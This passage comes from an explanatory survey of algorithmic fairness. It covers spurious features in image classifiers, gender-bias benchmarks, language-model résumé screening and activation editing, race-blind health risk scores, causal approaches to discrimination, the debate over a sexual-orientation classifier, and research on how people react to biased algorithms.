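| a = 1, b = 1, c = 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

If people in one group differ from one another mainly in b and people in another group mainly in c, deleting s increases the error for the first group and reduces it for the second. Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data does not remove this problem. Even if s and y are unrelated in both the training and the test data, deleting s can increase or reduce the error, depending on the other features.

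They found similar effects in real data. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 photographs to predict whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with or without information about whether the person wore earrings.

| People in the photographs | Share of all | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
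| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Overall accuracy fell by only one point, but it rose by 26 points for people who wore only earrings and fell by 11 points for those who wore both. In a classifier of toxic comments, the researchers replaced 17 identity words with a placeholder. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, while accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40 points. A website's operator might still accept this trade-off if they cared much more about false alarms than about missed abuse.

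Deleting one spurious feature can also increase a model's dependence on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour from a lipstick-detection model that used hair colour and earrings, accuracy for people who wore only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

Unlabelled data can recover some of the lost accuracy. The researchers used the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a model without the feature on both those labels and the original ones. It reached 83.2% accuracy, almost as high as that of the model that used earrings. In another experiment, with images of handwritten digits, removing a feature reduced accuracy less when there was more labelled training data.

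### Flowers, daisies and butterflies

In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to sort the features of an image classifier into core and spurious ones. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took 232 classes and the five learned features that mattered most for each, which gave 1,160 pairs of class and feature. Five workers judged each pair. They saw images that showed what the feature responded to, along with a description and photographs of the class, and said whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Singla and Feizi called a feature core for a class if most workers chose the main object, and spurious if most chose either of the other answers. The workers judged 160 pairs spurious.

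*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 pairs were spurious. At least one of the five features was spurious for 357 classes, and all five were spurious for 15. To check the results, people also judged whether each feature picked out the same thing in a larger set of images. It did for 96% of the core pairs and 87% of the spurious ones.

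The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) describe a feature that responds to flowers, which is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Nobody could label it core or spurious from its activations alone, because the label depends on which class the network is predicting. The researchers ranked the images in each class by how strongly the spurious features were present, and all 89 models they tested were less accurate overall on images where these features were weak. For example, a model may recognise an otter in water but not on land.

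Workers can easily understand a question about where something is in the picture, but it covers only one sense of "irrelevant". Water is evidence for an otter because otters live near it, but under this rule it is spurious. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of a person proudly holding a tench, a kind of fish. ImageNet has no label for an angler, so only the fish counts as relevant, although someone describing the photograph would also mention the person.

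The rule could also miss a socially loaded feature that is part of the main object. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues examined a classifier of blond and brown hair in celebrity photographs and found features that focused on faces. The images that activated such a feature most strongly appeared to show people of one race, and those that activated it least appeared to show people of another. A worker who took "the person" as the main object could have called the face a core feature. The researchers knew the task was about hair, so they treated race as spurious. They expected the classifier to make errors on brown-skinned people with blond hair but did not measure these errors.

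### Backgrounds in tests of gender bias

Spurious features can also distort the tests that researchers use to measure bias. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four collections of photographs. They trained classifiers to guess whether a photograph showed a man or a woman from only part of its content. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those given only the background, with the person blacked out, were right 58% to 66% of the time.

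One common test asks a model questions such as "Can this person become a teacher?" and measures bias as

gap = share of "Yes" answers for men − share of "Yes" answers for women

Hirota and colleagues made small changes to the photographs that did not alter anyone's perceived gender, then measured the gap again. Slightly blurring the background changed one model's gap on one collection by 166%. Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the same model's gap by 20% on average. Changes in lighting, which had little connection with gender in three of the collections, usually had little effect.

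These percentages can make a small change look large. If blurring raised a gap from 2 to 5 percentage points, the increase would count as a 150% change. The researchers left out gaps close to zero for this reason, but the remaining gaps could still be small.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that current tests often measure responses to objects and backgrounds instead of gender bias. This follows if the aim is to isolate the direct effect of a person's gender. But suppose a model is less likely to predict that people in kitchens could become salespeople, and more of the women in its users' photographs are in kitchens. The model would then give worse answers for women even if it made no use of gender. A test of the overall difference between men and women should therefore include the kitchens, because they are part of the explanation. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a collection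 without such features, and recommend reporting how much each bias score changes when these features change.

### Screening job applicants

Context also changed the results in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which tested language models as screeners of job applications. The models decided whether to invite each applicant to an interview. The researchers used real résumés from information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the researchers averaged the results over the four.

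With simple prompts, the instructions kept interview rates nearly equal across race and gender. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and white applicants rose from 2 percentage points to 11 in Mistral Small 24B. It was 6 to 9 points in three leading models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest difference by race or gender in any test was 12 points.

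Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. An earlier screening tool at Amazon, which Bell and Wang mention, had ranked women's résumés lower after learning mostly from men's. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity had caused the new bias, but removing that language made little difference.

The prompt's format had effects that would have been hard to predict. Asking the three leading models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (The researchers used an older Claude model for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.) The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In a separate test of Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning mode, changing the name reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and none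 of the explanations mentioned either attribute.

Even without names to indicate race, open models also favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. The colleges may differ in prestige and other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that the models inferred race.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. At each layer, they did the following:

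1. Average the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, using a separate set of artificial examples.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide by how much each activation normally varies. Rescale the result to length 1 to get a direction, u.
3. Calculate how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to that midpoint.

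They did the same for gender. For an activation v, the edit for one direction is

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u is the activation's position along the direction. If the group averages are at 1 and 3, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves back by 0.8, and one at 1.3 moves forward by 0.7, so both end up at 2.

In the open models, this reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also reduced the preference for applicants from Howard and Morehouse, which supports the idea that race was involved. The prompts still included the instructions against bias, so the comparison is between instructions alone and instructions plus editing. In Ahsan and Wallace's clinical tasks, by contrast, an instruction had worked better than switching off race latents. The results may differ because Karvonen and Marks edited whole directions at every layer, while Ahsan and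 Wallace switched off a few latents in at most five layers.

In most of the models, the edit only slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, but by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

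An employer can edit a model's activations only with access to its internals, which companies do not usually give to users of their commercial models. Someone also has to decide which attributes to remove. Karvonen and Marks tested only for bias between Black and white applicants and between men and women, so the edit might leave a bias against older or disabled applicants untouched. Most of their prompts lacked a detailed job description, so the study measures whether the models treated similar applicants alike, but not whether they invited the people best suited to the job.

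## Whether a fitted model can be neutral

An employer who removes names from résumés before a model screens them may well call the screening neutral. People who call a model neutral may mean that it cannot treat groups differently if it isn't given race or gender, that it only reflects what is in the data, or that it has no values of its own, unlike a prejudiced manager.

### A health score without race

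American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients with complex health needs and offer them extra care. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products. Its developers had left race out, unlike the kidney formulas, which had a term for it.

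The study used the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically became candidates for the extra care. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness in their test results than white patients with the same score.

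To find out how many Black patients were missing out, the researchers simulated a different selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally healthy, according to NIHCM, an American health-care research foundation. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

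The gap arose because the software predicted how much patients' care would cost, and the hospital used that prediction to measure how much help each patient needed. Patients who have trouble getting care have lower costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each chronic illness leads to $2,500 of care a year for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five each receive $10,000 of care, so a perfect forecast of costs gives them the same score. A model given only the number of illnesses could not make this forecast, because it would have to predict the same cost for everyone with five. But a model given past bills could predict the Black patient's lower cost without a race column. Adding race would only give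 the model another way to learn that care for Black patients costs less.

Checking the scores against actual costs would not have exposed the problem, since Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same. In models the researchers trained themselves, changing the target from total cost to the number of active chronic illnesses raised Black patients' share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. They also worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

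The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect target. Someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses as well as smaller bills, so a model that predicts diagnoses may still understate that person's needs. An insurer that only wanted to forecast its spending would have had no reason to replace the original target.

*The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes a similar difficulty with software for parole decisions. Its developers could leave out ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number can reflect past racial bias in policing. Most data contain some bias of this kind, so developers may have to choose between deleting everything and keeping biased data. With images, they may not know what to delete, since networks can recognise race in X-rays and nobody knows how.

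### Department choice at Berkeley

If most inputs carry some information about race or gender, developers have to decide which ones a model may use. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) suggests drawing a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Developers can then examine every route by which a protected attribute such as gender affects the decision.

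*Fair Enough?* (2023) uses as its main example graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants got in. The paper explains that men applied more often to departments that admitted a large share of applicants of both sexes, and women more often to departments that admitted few. Within departments, women on the whole did slightly better than men.

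For example, suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, whatever their gender. If 800 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, 52% of the men and 28% of the women get in.

Kilbertus and colleagues call department choice a resolving variable, which means that gender influences it in a way that "we accept as non-discriminatory". They use "proxy" more narrowly than usual, for a variable that gender influences and that should not affect the decision, such as a first name. From what they call the skeptic viewpoint, every route from gender to the decision is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. From the benevolent viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A route through variables that nobody has labelled as either is therefore a problem from the skeptic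 viewpoint but acceptable from the benevolent one.

Choosing the label requires facts as well as a moral judgement. If women avoided the less competitive departments because they preferred other subjects, many people would accept department choice as a resolving variable. Most would not accept it if women stayed away because staff had told them they did not belong there, even though the admission figures could be identical. Someone might object even in the first case, because the university decides how many places each department has. An admissions officer could reasonably treat those numbers as fixed, but the people who set the university's budget could not.

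Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on data about who applied and who got in can always detect this kind of discrimination, even after people have labelled the resolving variables, because two different causal graphs can produce exactly the same data. In a later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes the labelling as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

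Ordinary fairness measures involve the same judgement, though less openly. *Fair Enough?* calls choosing a measure "a form of causal reasoning in disguise". If no variable counts as resolving, the causal test resembles demographic parity, which requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups. If only the true outcome counts as resolving, the test resembles equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups among people with the same outcome. In the health software, the recorded outcome was cost, so anyone who accepted it as a resolving variable would have missed the problem.

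Even after people agree that something is a proxy, deleting it may not remove its influence. Suppose the bank from the first section decides that its postcode district is a proxy. Expensive short-term lenders are the only lenders with branches there, so living in the district adds two high-cost loans to a person's record on average. With invented weights, the model is

log-odds of default = baseline + λ × district + 0.3 × high-cost loans

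If the bank deletes the district, which sets λ to 0, living there still raises the log-odds by 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Kilbertus and colleagues would keep the district in the model and set λ to −0.6, so the two effects cancel. In general, if a proxy raises a feature by β and that feature has weight w, the proxy's weight must be −βw. The bank therefore needs to know the district to remove its influence. It could object that the extra loans do make repayment harder, but then it would be treating the loans as a resolving variable.

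People also disagree about using a protected attribute to help a group. *Laypeople’s Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) compares attitudes to fair algorithms, discriminatory ones and "affirmative" ones, which favour marginalised groups. Liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones, while conservatives and members of the dominant racial group rated them as negatively as discriminatory ones. They disagreed partly because they had different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

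### Sexual orientation in dating photographs

People choose a model's data and explain its results, so it is incomplete to describe the model as only a summary of the data. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) used 35,326 photographs of white Americans from a dating website. Face-recognition software turned each face into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier used to predict whether the person was gay or straight according to their own profile.

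Given one photograph of a gay person and one of a straight person, the classifier identified which was which 81% of the time for men and 71% for women. With five photographs of each person, it was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Human judges who saw single photographs were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

Despite these percentages, most of the people the classifier picks out as gay could be straight. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's answer to critics, gives the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Even with five photographs of each man, 53 of the 100 men with the highest scores would be straight.

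Wang and Kosinski also offered a biological explanation. According to the prenatal hormone theory, gay men were exposed to lower levels of certain male hormones before birth than straight men, and lesbians to higher levels than straight women, and this exposure affected both their faces and whom they were attracted to. Wang and Kosinski wrote that their results provide "strong support" for this theory, as quoted in The Conversation.

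In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell suspected that the classifier had learned how people present themselves. They looked at average faces from the study and asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and sexuality. The table compares the two explanations for some of the differences between gay and straight men.

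| Difference in the average faces | Wang and Kosinski's explanation | Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gay men have fainter beards | Less exposure to male hormones before birth | Fashion: straight men under 31 were 75% more likely to have serious facial hair, but the difference disappeared among men in their 40s |
| Straight men have darker skin | Testosterone can darken skin | Sunlight: straight men were 29% more likely to work outdoors |
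| Gay men have narrower jaws and larger foreheads | Hormones before birth | Camera angle: a photograph from below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead |

Gay men and lesbians also wore glasses more often than straight people, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. For pairs of one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wore eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither did, was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions about make-up, hair length, lipstick, glasses and outdoor work raised this to 70%, close to the classifier's 71%. Guessing from height was right only 51% of the time.

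This shows that presentation could account for the result in women. It is weaker evidence about what the classifier used, because the survey covered different people and the critics did not run the classifier. They also gave no comparable score for men, for whom the classifier had done better. They based their camera-angle explanation on details such as the nostrils and eyebrows in the average faces, and did not measure the angles.

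Kosinski and Wang reply that the face-recognition software was designed to recognise the same person in different photographs, which should make it less sensitive to temporary changes such as grooming. Using only the outline of the face, the classifier was over 70% accurate for men and over 60% accurate for women. It also worked on Facebook photographs, and maps of the areas important to its predictions highlighted the face rather than the background.

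None of this separates biology from presentation very well. A beard or a different camera angle can change the outline of a face, and a map that highlights the chin does not show whether the classifier responds to bone or hair. People also choose their Facebook pictures. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people identified gay men from Facebook photographs 58% of the time, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures. They add that the face-recognition software was still sensitive to expression, since another researcher could use its numbers to tell happy faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy.

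John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) tested new models for predicting sexual orientation on 20,910 photographs from dating websites. A neural network was right 68% of the time for men and 77% for women. Changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair and head position hardly affected the models' predictions, and head position was not correlated with sexual orientation, which counts against the camera-angle explanation. But a model given only heavily blurred faces was still right 63% of the time for men and 72% for women, so brightness or colour carried much of the information. Leuner left open how much of the result came from face shape and how much from grooming and lifestyle. Kosinski and Wang also count a 2022 study by a different Wang as a successful replication. Its title, *Presentation in self-posted facial images can expose sexual orientation*, attributes the signal to how people present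 themselves.

The replications support the finding that such photographs contain information about sexual orientation, but not the theory about hormones. In a later note, Kosinski and Wang say that their study was not designed to test that theory, and that the theory's agreement with the results supports the classifier's validity. But the classifier cannot be evidence for the theory if the theory is also the reason to trust the classifier's features. Someone who believed that fashion explained the differences could use the same classifier and scores to support that view.

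The choice of data also limited what the classifier could learn. Everyone in the study was white, bisexual people were left out, and the photographs came from people who had stated their orientation on a dating website. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) criticises studies of this kind for removing the social context from something inherently social. Kosinski and Wang are right, however, that the threat to privacy does not depend on why the classifier works. A government that wanted to persecute gay people could use a classifier that relies on glasses and eyeshadow as easily as one that relies on jaw shape.

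### Values in the design of a model

A fitted formula has no values in the sense that it has no opinions or wishes, but the people who build it make choices that depend on values. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Such bias can come from existing social practices, from technical decisions, or, once people use the system, from circumstances that its designers did not expect.

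One of their examples is the software that American travel agents used to book flights in the 1980s. It listed trips with a single airline above trips that combined two airlines. This put foreign airlines at a disadvantage, because they could not fly routes within the United States and relied on American airlines for connecting flights. Travel agents usually booked from the first screen, so these airlines lost customers. The rule applied to every airline and did not mention nationality, but it favoured American ones.

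Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition requires unfairness, so measurement alone cannot establish this kind of bias. One could measure how many bookings the foreign airlines lost, but would still have to judge whether a preference for single-airline trips was a fair reason for the loss.

Gabbrielle Johnson (2023) makes a more general argument in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, drawing on feminist philosophy of science. Many models can fit the same data equally well, so developers need some other reason to choose between them, such as a preference for simplicity. That preference can affect people. In Khani and Liang's photographs, for instance, removing the earrings feature made a model simpler, which helped people who wore only earrings but hurt those who also wore lipstick.

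Johnson also argues that any prediction about new cases can be wrong, and that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad each error would be. For example, if software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime uses a low threshold for "high risk", courts may detain more people who would not have reoffended, while a high threshold may lead them to release more people who will.

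The software can report a probability and leave the threshold to the judge. This removes one value-laden choice from the model, but somebody still has to decide what the probability refers to. Courts want to know about future crimes, but nobody has a complete record of those, so developers often use new arrests as the target. If police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, the model will give that group higher scores even if its forecasts of arrests are perfect. Developers made a similar choice when they used costs as a proxy for medical need.

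Human decisions also involve values, and can be harder to examine than an algorithm's. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A manager who rejects a woman can give a plausible reason, and may not know whether it is the real one. With an algorithm, investigators can look at which outcome the developers chose to predict, which data they used and which inputs they allowed. They can also change an applicant's details and run the algorithm again, which they cannot do with the manager's past decision.

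This argument is compatible with Johnson's, because it requires that outsiders be able to examine the choices behind a model, even if those choices weren't neutral. The health software supports both arguments. Its developers' choice of target had a large effect on Black patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the gap to that choice because they had the scores, costs and medical records. They note that such access is rare. Most large-scale algorithms belong to companies that don't share them, so researchers usually have to test them from outside. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the benefits will not come automatically and that the law would have to require suitable records.

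### Reactions to discrimination by algorithms

People may see less need to check an algorithm for discrimination than to check a person, so better methods for detecting it may go unused. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can Algorithms Legitimize Discrimination?*, found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that disadvantaged women or a racial minority if an algorithm, rather than a person, had made it. Members of stigmatised groups showed the same pattern. Participants believed that algorithms apply the same rules to everyone and ignore who the person is. This belief also made them more likely to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against possible discrimination.

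The belief is partly correct, since the health software applied one formula to every patient and the travel software applied one rule to every airline. But a rule applied to everyone can still treat groups unequally, because it may use a measure that understates one group's needs.

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues examined anger and blame in the eight studies of *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. They took their basic scenario from Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool. In the first study, 240 Americans read that either a personnel specialist or an algorithm had rated résumés from one to five stars and discriminated against women. Other studies used a quasi-representative British sample and employees of Norwegian technology companies.

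The researchers found that people were less outraged by an algorithm than by a person, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or legally liable. The researchers had recognised that an algorithm might cause more outrage, since it can reject thousands of applicants where a manager might reject hundreds. A company also got less credit for reducing gender inequality if it had done so with an algorithm.

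Participants had reason to judge the motives differently, since a program cannot dislike women. But that is a poor reason to excuse the company, which chose the program and could have tested it. The rejected applicants lose the same opportunities in either case.

However, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports that, across four studies with 1,252 participants, people saw algorithms as more motivated by sexism than humans who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflict is not simply between two research groups. The result may depend on the scenario or on what participants have heard about biased algorithms. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) also describes the earlier evidence as showing that, under some circumstances, even people from groups protected by discrimination law may not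 respond negatively to a discriminatory algorithm.

### AI as white

People may think of AI as having a race, even when it has no face or voice. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026) reports five main studies and eight supplementary ones on this. *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first two. In one, 459 American adults chose a racial or ethnic group for six technologies, including AI, a chatbot and a self-driving car. They chose "white" 72% of the time on average.

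Having to pick a group from a list could have led participants to make an association they would not otherwise have made, so the researchers let another 465 people write any answer they liked. These participants named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were "white", or about 53% of all answers. Both samples had equal numbers of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic participants, and the pattern did not depend on the participant's own race. In a supplementary study with a "no race" option, people who chose a race still tended to choose white.

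The association may come partly from pictures and films. *The Whiteness of AI*, by Cave and Dihal, describes how robots, virtual assistants, stock images and films mostly present intelligent machines as white in colour, ethnicity or both. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz also suggest that people think about who writes the software, who uses it and whose knowledge is in its training data. The evidence on robots is less consistent. Scientific American reports that studies often disagree about whether people see robots as having a race.

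In the studies by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, people who associated AI more strongly with whiteness tended to trust its recommendations more. This does not show that the association causes the trust, since familiarity with AI or a favourable view of technology companies might affect both. A comparison of training data gives stronger evidence that race affects how people value AI. Participants assigned less intellectually demanding tasks to systems described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to identical systems described as trained on data from white adults. They treated a system with no stated data source like the one described as trained on white adults' data, which suggests that they did not see that data as a limitation.

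Gamez-Djokic told Dolan that the research began with doubts about the common assumption that technology is "somehow neutral". The studies connect perceived whiteness with trust, but people can trust a system for its competence without thinking it is impartial. In a project described in the Russell Sage Foundation's *The Whiteness of AI and Its Implications for Employment Outcomes*, the two researchers plan to test whether people who see AI as white also see it as more objective or neutral.
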